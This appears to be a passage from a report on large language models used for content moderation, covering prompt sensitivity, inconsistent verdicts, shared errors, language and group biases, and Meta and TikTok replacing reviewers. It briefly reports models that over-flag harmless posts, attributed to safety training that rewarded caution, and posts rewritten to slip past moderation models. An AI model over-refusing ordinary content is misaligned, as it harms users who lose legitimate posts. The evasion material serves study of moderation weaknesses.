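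Even without an attacker, a small edit to the prompt can change a verdict, as punctuation did in the Spotify researchers' test. *Safety-Flag* tested two other changes on four small open models, using three sets of texts. Rewording the policy changed whether a model mainly flagged too much or too little in only one of the 12 combinations of model and text set. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" changed this in four. Two of the models were apparently biased towards one of the answer positions.

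The order of the rules may matter too. Google's four-policy prompt did worst on the last policy, though that policy may also have been the hardest to combine with the others. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), small models labelled hate speech differently depending on the personality type they were told to adopt.

Majumdar and colleagues found their models more stable. As they added detail to Bluesky's policy, Gemma 4 kept the same verdict on 95% of random posts, and Qwen 3.5 on 96%. But nearly all of the random posts were harmless and easy to clear, so the 95% figure overstates how stable the decisions that affect users were. Gemma's verdict changed on about 50 posts, more than the 38 or so that it flagged under the full policy. Some of these changes were improvements, since the added detail included exceptions.

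Running the same prompt twice can also produce different verdicts, because a model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Engineers can set the model to always pick the most likely word. *Safety-Flag* used that setting and found that error rates hardly changed over three runs. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), models judged whether claims in hateful messages were worth fact-checking, repeating the task three times. In fewer than 3% of cases, the verdicts varied so much that a person had to decide.

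Verdicts are less stable on other tasks. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) ran recent Claude models ten times on each of 26 programming tasks, and on average 81% of the runs agreed with the most common verdict. Opus 4.8, the strongest model tested, gave the same verdict all ten times on only 7 of the 26 tasks in one set-up and 11 in the other. Checking code for security flaws is quite different from judging posts, but the result is a reason to measure how consistently even a strong model repeats its verdicts.

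Changes of version can have larger effects. The two releases of GPT-3.5 that Kumar and colleagues compared on Reddit differed by 23 percentage points in median recall, so at least that change would have shown up in an overall score. *Safety-Flag*'s results for two small OpenAI models show how a score can hide one:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 5.7% | 9.7% |
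| Harmful texts missed | 24.9% | 19.4% |

If a platform received 100,000 posts, 2.7% of them violations, and these error rates held, the newer model would catch about 150 more violations but wrongly flag about 3,900 more harmless posts. Its accuracy on the test was still slightly higher because half of the test's texts were harmful.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Before platforms used LLMs widely, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, showed how much a toxicity classifier can depend on a choice people rarely consider, the random seed. This number sets some of the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the training examples. They trained the same classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model.

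On 34% of the test texts, at least one of the 35 versions disagreed with the others. Any two versions disagreed on only 8.3% of texts on average. Both figures can be true because a single dissenter is enough to make a text count as disputed. The researchers calculate that on a typical disputed text, 14% of the versions gave one verdict and 86% the other. The chance that two versions picked at random disagree about such a text is

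2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24

and 24% of 34% is about 8%.

The versions disagreed more often about texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed about some texts that the annotators all agreed on. Ambiguity in the text therefore can't explain all of the disagreement.

Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides some cases by flipping a coin. They argue that restricting speech for such a reason violates freedom of expression and fair procedure, however accurate the model is on average. The company has no better reason to deploy one seed than another, and a user can't tell from the deployed model that the post would have stayed up under a different seed.

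The comparison with a coin is somewhat unfair, because once a company has chosen a version, the same text gets the same verdict every time. The 8.3% figure is also the one to compare with human reviewers. Pairs of moderators disagreed in 13% and 23% of cases in the two Reddit audits described earlier, so the classifiers look more consistent than people, though the texts were different. The stronger part of the argument is that nobody knows which verdicts are arbitrary. Two moderators who disagree can discuss the rule, but a platform that runs one model never sees where another version would have disagreed.

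The classifiers were small, and even the published model classified only 58 to 68% of texts correctly in three of the four datasets. LLMs are more capable, but choosing between them raises the same problem. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research in which LLMs often disagreed strongly about the same content. Models given the same policy also disagreed about some Bluesky posts. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) examined four LLM classifiers that all scored above 0.95 on a standard hate speech test, and it cites audits in which such systems still labelled identical content differently.

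Average accuracy doesn't show these disagreements, because two models can make mistakes on different posts and still get the same score. It can also hide a model's weakness on disguised posts if the test contains few of them. Suppose a model catches 90% of ordinary violations and 20% of disguised ones. If 5% of the violations in a test are disguised, the model's overall recall is 86.5%. If evaders learn what works and half of the violations on the platform are disguised, recall falls to 55%, even though the model hasn't changed.

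### One mistake, repeated everywhere

Suppose 1,000 people use the classified-ads site to offer houseplants "free to a good home". If many human reviewers share the work and each makes unrelated mistakes on 5% of adverts, they will wrongly remove about 50 of these. A model may also be wrong on 5% of all adverts, but if it treats that phrase as a sign of a live animal, it will wrongly remove all 1,000. Running the same model again would probably not correct the mistake.

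*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each organisation and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that if every platform used the same model, they would all make the same errors. A harmless post removed from one site would be removed from all of them, and a disguise that worked on one would work on the rest.

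Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

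The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants ranked by a randomly chosen LLM. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. With independent random rankings, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But part of that gap is legitimate, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low with every employer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect if nothing were wrong. For example, two moderation models should agree about an obvious threat.

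Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they share the same training and guidance. An advantage of a shared model is that the site can correct the houseplant mistake for every seller by adding a sentence to the policy, though only after noticing the mistake.

### What each remedy costs and misses

A platform can start by running a fixed set of labelled posts through the model after every change. Jian and colleagues paid expert annotators about 2.45 yuan, or roughly 35 US cents, per post. If two people label each post and a third checks it at the same rate, 1,000 posts cost about $1,000. *Safety-Flag* could rank its models reliably with about 100 texts from each of seven sources, but those models differed greatly. On 100 harmless posts, the two OpenAI models would wrongly flag about 6 and 10, a difference that could easily be chance. On 1,000, they would wrongly flag 57 and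 97, which is much less likely to be chance. The platform should also count how many individual verdicts changed, which costs nothing extra. Even a large set can't reveal a disguise that people invented after the platform collected the posts.

Running the model several times catches random variation. Five runs at one cent each would raise the price of a million verdicts from $10,000 to $50,000, so a platform would probably reserve this for doubtful posts. It won't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The calculation uses ρ, the correlation between the copies' errors, which was about 0.68:

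effective number = 10 / (1 + 9 × ρ) = 1.4

Forecasting is a different task, but the formula applies to any group of judges whose errors are correlated. The probability a model gives its answer in a single run can also be more useful than repeated runs for finding doubtful verdicts. In *Safety-Flag*, it predicted the model's errors better than agreement among five runs did.

Votes among different models work better, but running each model adds to the cost. Kath and colleagues describe a project in which three LLMs labelled 48,330 examples of media bias by majority vote. Classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as classifiers trained on human labels. Votes also reduce the arbitrariness that Gomez and colleagues found. If every disputed text split their classifiers 14 to 86, one classifier picked at random would give the minority verdict 14% of the time, and a majority vote among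 three would give it about 5% of the time. The majority can still be wrong. When Jian and colleagues tested rewrites developed to get past one leading model on another, about half still got through. A second model would therefore have caught the other half, but only if the platform acted whenever either model flagged a post, which would also lead to more wrong removals.

Version pinning means staying with one dated release of a model instead of taking automatic updates. It prevents surprises like the change in GPT-3.5 and takes little effort at first. But the platform keeps the old model's mistakes, misses improvements, and lets evaders keep working against the same model. It also has to switch models when the provider withdraws the release, unless it runs a downloaded model on its own machines. Neumann and colleagues recommend sensitivity analyses, which test how verdicts respond to changes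 in the prompt. Pinning makes these easier to interpret, because any difference in verdicts must come from the prompt or from chance.

People can catch errors that every model shares, but only if they also see posts the model is confident about. In *Safety-Flag*, removing the least confident half of the verdicts cut one Gemma model's error rate from 17% to 8%, but a quarter of the remaining verdicts from another model, OLMo, were still wrong. Checking a random sample of 1,000 posts at 15 cents each costs $150 and would turn up about 24 errors at the rates used earlier for Gemini on Bluesky. That is enough to reveal a sharp rise in errors, but a mistake that affects one post in 10,000 would probably not appear in the sample.

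Users find some of these rarer errors. Every disguised post that Jian and colleagues collected was discovered because somebody reported it. But nobody reports a harmless post after it has been removed, so the platform may not learn of its mistake with the houseplant posts until a seller complains.

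## Uneven errors across languages and groups

A model that reacts to a particular word will make most of its mistakes about the people who use that word. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, includes "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". The second is hateful, but the first uses a word that gay people have reclaimed from those who used it as an insult. HateCheck's creators tested four systems in 2021, two of them commercial. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that all four wrongly flagged most of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The systems handled friendly swearing almost perfectly, probably because they had seen far more of it in training.

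A platform's average error rate can be low even while gay users lose posts that break no rule. Missed abuse is uneven too, since a model may catch abuse in English but miss the same abuse in Arabic.

### Where the errors come from

One cause is a shortage of training text. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 people who work on language software or the detection of harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Some had worked at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. They also described problems that arise before a model judges anything, such as in how software splits words. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", joins a root meaning "speak" to one ending for the future and another for emphasis. Software that splits words by how often strings of letters occur tends to cut such words in the wrong places, and the model then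 learns from meaningless pieces. A Quechua linguist said results improved significantly with software that followed the grammar.

The interviews show how errors arise but not how often. Some of the faults come from older systems. For example, software for processing Tamil reduced a word for nipples to the word for "sprout", so the detector ignored it. LLMs don't usually reduce words to their roots, though they do split them into pieces.

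Errors also arise when labellers don't know the dialect. One company assigned Kenyan moderators posts in Swahili dialects they didn't understand, partly because its software was bad at identifying the language. In India, "shuttlecock" can be an insult for a Muslim woman who wears a burqa, and a labeller who had never heard it used that way would mark the insult as harmless.

This problem also occurs in English, which has plenty of training text, so more text would not solve it. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. People who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less inclined to label it offensive, so some of the bias came from the labellers.

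Policies and scoring tools also reflect assumptions about what counts as an insult. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that Americans call a friend "dawg", a word Kenyans find disrespectful, and that "fat", an insult in America, can be a compliment in parts of Africa. Google's toxicity scorer, Perspective, applied the American meanings. An LLM given an English policy against "body-shaming" could easily do the same.

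The way a developer trains a model can make it prone to either missing abuse or flagging too much. In research described by Kath and colleagues, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which were trained to follow instructions using worked examples, tended to miss abuse. The researchers blamed training sets in which most examples were harmless. Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5, which were also trained on people's ratings of their answers, tended to flag too much, which the researchers attributed to safety training that rewarded caution. All four models are old, and a current model may lean either way. A cautious model may also treat any mention of a group as a sign of abuse, as the PlayStation classifiers did with friendly mentions of minorities.

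### Commercial services and the names of groups

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in five commercial services that score texts for fixed categories of harm. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four public datasets and comparing eight groups. The table shows results for two of the datasets. HateXplain contains short posts with mostly explicit hate. ToxiGen contains partly machine-written statements, many of which demean a group without using a slur.

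| Service | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

The 33% miss rate reported for OpenAI is probably an underestimate. Half the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the OpenAI service's reported accuracy of 70% would mean that it missed about 54% of them. Either way, the services flagged many harmless texts when offensive words were common, and missed much of the hateful text that didn't use such words.

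Google's service did worst on some groups. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless texts.

Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of a group's name by replacing a majority group's name with a minority group's in otherwise unchanged sentences. Using "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average increase across all terms for LGBTQIA+ people was only 0.05, and terms for Latin American people often lowered the score. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased on this test.

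The researchers also reread a sample of about 2,000 errors. Between 6% and 9% of each service's wrong flags were on counter-speech, which answers or quotes hate in order to oppose it. But the researchers judged 2% to 13% of the texts labelled harmless in the sample to be hateful, so some of the errors in the table come from wrong labels in the datasets.

These services are now more than two years old, and a site could not give them its own definition of hate. An LLM can be told who is speaking and that reclaimed slurs are allowed. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* gave models a hate speech policy and simulated posts that varied the slur and the user's demographic details. The larger models' decisions were close to those of 1,854 people, though demographic biases remained. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content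 moderation* also found that GPT-4o recognised when members of a group may use a reclaimed slur.

That is good evidence that an LLM can make the distinction when it is given the author's identity, but on a real platform it often lacks that information. The company would have to guess a user's race or sexuality, which is intrusive, or trust the user's profile, which anyone can fake. The result may also depend on which model the platform buys. The Annenberg School for Communication describes a test in which Fasching and Lelkes ran 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems and got inconsistent verdicts.

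### Newer models in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes safety tools, tested five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the sentences. The researchers compared harmless sentences that look like hate, such as counter-speech, with hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swear words. Three of the systems were guard models, which are LLMs trained to screen chatbot conversations. These are the results for the two larger ones, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, in six of the languages:

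| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The models flagged fewer harmless Hindi sentences because they recognised less Hindi content of any kind. If a platform published only its wrong flags, Hindi speakers would therefore appear to get the best service.

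A bigger model helped in most languages but did little for Arabic and romanised Hindi, where detection was weakest. The average AUROC (the chance that a hateful sentence scores above a harmless one) across nine languages rose from 0.65 with the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8-billion one. It rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54, close to guessing, in romanised Hindi. The bigger model also missed more hate than the smaller one in both languages. PolyGuard was no better at distinguishing hateful from harmless sentences in these languages, although its developers had trained it on both, so a developer's list of supported languages is a poor guide to how well a model works in them.

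Individual native speakers could usually judge the sentences correctly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi. In French, however, people labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful, and the guard models did at least as well as the people.

These results probably understate what a platform could achieve. The guard models apply a broad safety policy to chatbot requests and were not given a platform's definition of hate. Sabadin and colleagues also did not test the leading commercial LLMs, which may be much better at Arabic.

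Zeng, Guan and Matamoros-Fernández compared the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o mini with those of experts on Instagram memes and other images from Chinese-speaking communities. They focused on hate aimed at mainland Chinese people. Without worked examples, the models labelled too much as hate, described things that weren't there and missed linguistic and cultural references. Both models are old, but newer LLMs made the opposite mistake when they missed over a third of the disguised Chinese posts that Jian and colleagues collected. Speakers of one language can suffer from both mistakes at once, so a platform can't fix the problem just by making its model stricter or more lenient in that language.

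### Languages that never had a classifier

An LLM may be able to judge posts in languages for which no company has collected the thousands of labels that a classifier needs. Sabadin and colleagues' results give this some support. They tested a conventional toxicity classifier that had not been trained on Dutch, Polish or Portuguese. Its AUROC in those languages was between 0.59 and 0.63, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for the larger Qwen3Guard. But the classifier did no better in English, which it had been trained on. All three languages also have plenty of text online, and the test included no language with as little as Quechua.

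Low-resource languages, for which little data exists, matter most to this argument, but there is little research on them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers on LLMs that grade or judge text. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages studied in only eight of those papers.

Meta employees report that the company's AI moderation makes its worst mistakes outside English. An LLM could be much worse in Swahili than in English and still improve on the moderation Swahili had before, which may have been a keyword list or a reviewer who spoke another dialect. Employees who see the new system's mistakes every day may never have seen the abuse that the old one missed.

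To settle the matter, a platform would have to sample posts at random in each language, have native speakers of the right dialect label them, and run both the LLM and the system it replaced on the same posts. It would then publish how often each system wrongly flagged posts or missed violations in each language. None of the studies described here does this.

Comparing error rates across languages requires fairly large samples. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system's true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and researchers test 100 posts per language, the best and worst languages will differ by about nine points on average through chance alone. With 200 posts per language, a test has an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is ten points higher than the rest. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 800 posts per language. Qwen3Guard's miss rates for English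 and romanised Hindi differed by 68 points on about 140 sentences each, which is far too large a gap to be chance.

Violations are rare. At Bluesky's rate of 2.7%, finding 200 of them would mean labelling about 7,400 random posts per language. At 15 cents a label, the reviewing cost assumed earlier, labelling that many posts once in each of 80 languages would cost about $89,000. The cost would be higher with several labellers per post, or if the model usually misses a third of violations, as the best one did on Bluesky. It would still be small for a company with reviewers in more than 80 languages, though finding qualified labellers may be harder than paying them.

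### Local rules, local examples and translation

A platform that finds a gap could try to close it by writing rules for each language or region. A Kenyan version of a harassment policy could list "dawg" as an insult, and an Indian one could explain "shuttlecock". On Bluesky, detailed exceptions roughly halved the models' flagging, which suggests a clause permitting reclaimed slurs could help too. But none of these studies compared a local policy with a global one in the same language, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

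Word lists also go out of date. A Swahili researcher told Shahid and colleagues that people spread hatred during the 2007–08 Kenyan election with the word *madoadoa* ("spots"), but in 2022 used the title of a popular song. Sabadin and colleagues propose that moderators look instead for what a message does, such as demanding money or isolating somebody, because those acts recur in every language. What a message does can depend on who sends it, since "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is sinister from an unknown adult but innocent from an older sister planning a surprise. The idea is sensible, but they have not tested it, and the model would need to read more of people's private conversations to apply it.

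Local examples have worked better where there are many of them. Kuaishou's model, trained on its own Chinese videos, beat GPT-4o by 16 points, and Xiaohongshu's library of 40,000 past decisions did far better than a written policy alone. Few languages have that many examples. For *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, researchers fine-tuned open LLMs on hate speech collected from social media. Precision rose for every model, meaning a smaller share of their flags was wrong, but overall performance fell in Malay, Thai and Indonesian. This may be partly because some of the language samples had a poor balance of hateful and harmless posts. A small, unbalanced set of local examples can evidently make a model worse, so a platform should test the result in each language before using it.

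Translating posts into English is the cheapest option and lets a platform use its strongest model, but it adds a second source of mistakes. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) warns that methods that transfer knowledge between languages can amplify translation errors and cultural mismatches. Kenyan researchers interviewed by Shahid and colleagues said that Google Translate favoured outdated forms of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, over current slang. The Tamil word *mathikkalla* means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another, so a translator has to choose between the two meanings.

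Coded hate is especially easy to lose in translation. CyberWell, a non-profit that tracks antisemitism, gave the Oversight Board's inquiry into LLM moderation the example of a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews" in English. A literal translation would refer only to juice, so the insult would be lost. A platform could show the model both the original and the translation, so that the prompt at least contains the evidence.

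All three remedies need people who speak the language to write the rules, label the examples or notice bad translations. Prompting a model takes far fewer of them than training a classifier did, and a Swahili forum could write its own rules and test them on a few hundred of its posts. A global platform would have to hire such people in dozens of languages, many of them spoken in countries where it earns little. The linguist told Shahid and colleagues that when Quechua speakers approached Google about building a collection of texts, the company proposed that they work as volunteers.

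## What happened when Meta and TikTok replaced reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced AI moderation systems that work in the languages spoken by 98% of people online, far more languages than the 80 or so it had covered before. It also planned to use fewer outside reviewers, who had been covering many of those languages. It had already been giving LLMs more of the moderation work for over a year.

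### Meta hands over the review queue

In January 2025, Meta said it had started using LLMs for a second opinion on some posts before acting against them, as part of a wider effort to make fewer mistakes. In December 2024, it was removing millions of items a day, excluding large spam attacks, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals were wrong. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. It credited several measures that don't need an LLM, such as switching off its least accurate automated systems and raising the thresholds of others.

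By May 2025, Meta was also using LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule, much like the pre-filtering that Google had tested. Meta said LLMs were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", which it did not name. In December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) set out a plan to move to newer models over the next few years and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult work.

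Meta (2026) reported results from early tests in its March announcement, *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*. The new systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which a review team had caught. They found twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. In a broader test, one system reduced views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

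Most of these results concern fraud, where software has an obvious advantage. In one of Meta's examples, someone logs in to an account from a new location, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless by itself, and a reviewer may never see all three together. Success at catching this kind of fraud is little evidence that a model can tell a hateful joke from a friendly one.

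Meta promised to adopt the new systems only where they consistently did better than its existing methods. People would still decide the riskiest cases, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Accenture was among the companies that supplied Meta's outside moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta also cut about 8,000 of its own jobs that spring, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees.

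LLMs were already handling about half of human review requests in June, when the Financial Times reported that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. According to heise online, insiders told the paper that the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's AI investments and that the change could save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied this and said the reason was quality. Some insiders also thought the company was moving too fast, with too few measures of how well the models performed.

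Several outlets then misreported the 90% figure as a share of staff rather than a share of work. Hutchinson (2026) made this mistake in the headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. eMarketer's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* had it right in the headline but wrote "employees" in the text. The share of staff replaced could be much smaller than 90%. If the affected content types took up 60% of reviewers' time, a 90% cut in those reviews would remove 54% of the work, and Meta might give some of the reviewers other tasks. The figure is also easy to confuse with Meta's separate 2025 plan to automate up to 90% of its checks on the risks of new product features, which Connecticut Public covered in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025).

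### "13 percent fewer mistakes"

Since June, Meta has answered its critics by saying that, on average, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the fullest version of this response, which Meta gave the Guardian in November. Meta also said in that statement that users can appeal, that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules, and that claims of enforcement based on politics are baseless.

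If the numbers are right, the improvement is real, because changing a threshold could not both increase correct removals and reduce wrong ones. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. A system with 10% more correct removals and 13% fewer wrong ones would remove 990 correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%.

That calculation assumes "mistakes" means wrong removals. If Meta also counts missed violations as mistakes, the two numbers partly measure the same thing. Meta gives no sample size or margin of error, so the 13% could be a precise estimate or a result of chance.

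The correct answers apparently came from Meta's own experts. Meta explains in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. That is a sensible way to set the answers, but it doesn't show who the less accurate "humans" were. If they were contractors with 30 seconds per post, the result doesn't show that an LLM is more accurate than a well-trained employee with time to think. The model may also have had an advantage, since Meta trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the same specialists decided those appeals and set the correct answers for the test, the model had already learned how they tend to decide.

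An average over all languages can also hide a serious failure in some of them. In an invented example, reviewers make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in other languages. The new system makes 720 in English, a fall of 20%, and 150 in the others, a rise of 50%. The total falls from 1,000 to 870, or 13%. Meta's figure and its employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore both be true. An average over types of harm could similarly hide losses on satire or political speech if there were large gains on scams.

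It is also unclear which model Meta tested. Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. A new model can make quite different mistakes from the old one, as the earlier comparisons of OpenAI's releases showed. Yet the figures Meta gave in November from its "latest tests" were identical to those it had given in June, so either the results had not changed or Meta was repeating an old test.

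### Meta's published error rates

Meta's regular reports are better evidence than the two numbers, because they measure what happened on the platforms. To estimate precision, its staff take a sample of the content it has acted against and judge each item again. Two people may label an item, with a third deciding if they disagree, as Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes. (The page gets its own example backwards: it gives 98% precision as meaning that 98% of removals were wrong.)

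| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, rough estimate for Meta as a whole | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| July to September 2025 | over 90% | over 87% |
| End of June 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

The last row comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Precision on Instagram rose as LLMs took over half of the review requests. It should have fallen if LLMs had been making removals much less accurate on average. But the measurements stop soon after the spring layoffs, and they combine the decisions of LLMs, older software and people, so they can't show what caused the rise. They also cover posts and other content, so a wrongly disabled account would not necessarily appear in them.

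Precision can also improve because a platform lets more harmful material through. Social Media Today objected to Meta's 2025 figures, arguing that a company that removes much less will naturally make fewer mistakes. It also pointed out that Meta was finding less bullying before users reported it. Removing less doesn't by itself raise precision, but Meta's higher thresholds probably did.

Prevalence is the best check on missed violations. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credited to LLMs. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributed to world events.

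Meta was changing the way it measures prevalence at the same time. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, announced that the next reports would use AI to help with the measurement. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram had just risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. A fall of similar size on Facebook, just as AI was introduced into the labelling, might have a similar cause.

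Even a low error rate affects a lot of people at this scale. Meta mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that this was more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, which is over 570,000 a day in total. Cutting that by 13% would leave about 500,000 a day. In the next quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a short time.

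### Lost accounts

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises cases that the New York Times reported in July 2026. One involved Camille Hanson and her husband, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion under its fraud rules. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and allowed no further review. Constantin describes the rejection as automated, though Meta maintained that same month that people made the final decision on such appeals.

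Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. If the hackers posted such material, Meta was right to remove it and wrong only about who was responsible. A model that classified the posts correctly would have made the same mistake, because the relevant evidence was in the login history. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

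More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The petition shows that many users are unhappy, but not how many bans were wrong or whether wrongful bans became more common. Some signers may have broken the rules, and others may never have lost an account.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Only Meta can check this. If it is true, the bans aren't evidence against the new LLMs, but they are still evidence against cutting staff who could have reversed them, since according to Constantin the layoffs included people who judged accounts and handled appeals.

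### What employees told the Guardian

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees about the change. One employee, quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Another had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Employees also told the Guardian that the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that break no rule. Even users who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach a person who can help with a complicated case.

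These employees are unlikely to be wrong about whether a neighbouring team still exists. But those who deal with complaints see mostly failures, so they can't easily judge whether failures have become more common overall. Some may also fear for their own jobs, which could bias their accounts. Their complaint about languages deserves more weight than the rest, because it agrees with the independent tests in which open safety models missed most of the hate speech in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

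The Guardian also cited a count by Repro Uncensored, a group that records online censorship. The group logged 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the count depends on who knows about the group and reports to it, and it doesn't separate the decisions of LLMs from those of people or older software. It therefore can't establish that AI caused the increase, though it is a good reason for someone with access to Meta's records to investigate.

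### TikTok's layoffs

TikTok also replaced reviewers with software, while moving some of the work to cheaper places. In October 2024, it was planning job cuts in Britain as part of a wider reduction in its in-house moderation teams, which also affected about 500 employees in Malaysia, according to TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024).

In 2025 TikTok employed 400 people in Berlin. It planned to cut 150 trust and safety jobs and 15 in its livestreaming division, and to hand the work to AI or outside contractors, according to Eurofound (2025), the EU's agency for research on working conditions. The union ver.di called a one-day strike in July (Desmarais, 2025, for Euronews) and another in September. TikTok said the plan would move the team to fewer locations to improve efficiency, and pointed to the €1.7 billion it was spending on trust and safety that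 year, according to Net Influencer.

In a statement reproduced in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), ver.di objected that working conditions at the contractors were significantly worse. TBIJ found that some moderators in Colombia, employed by the contractor Teleperformance, earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, compared with about £2,000 in Britain. Some of TikTok's savings may therefore come from lower wages rather than better models.

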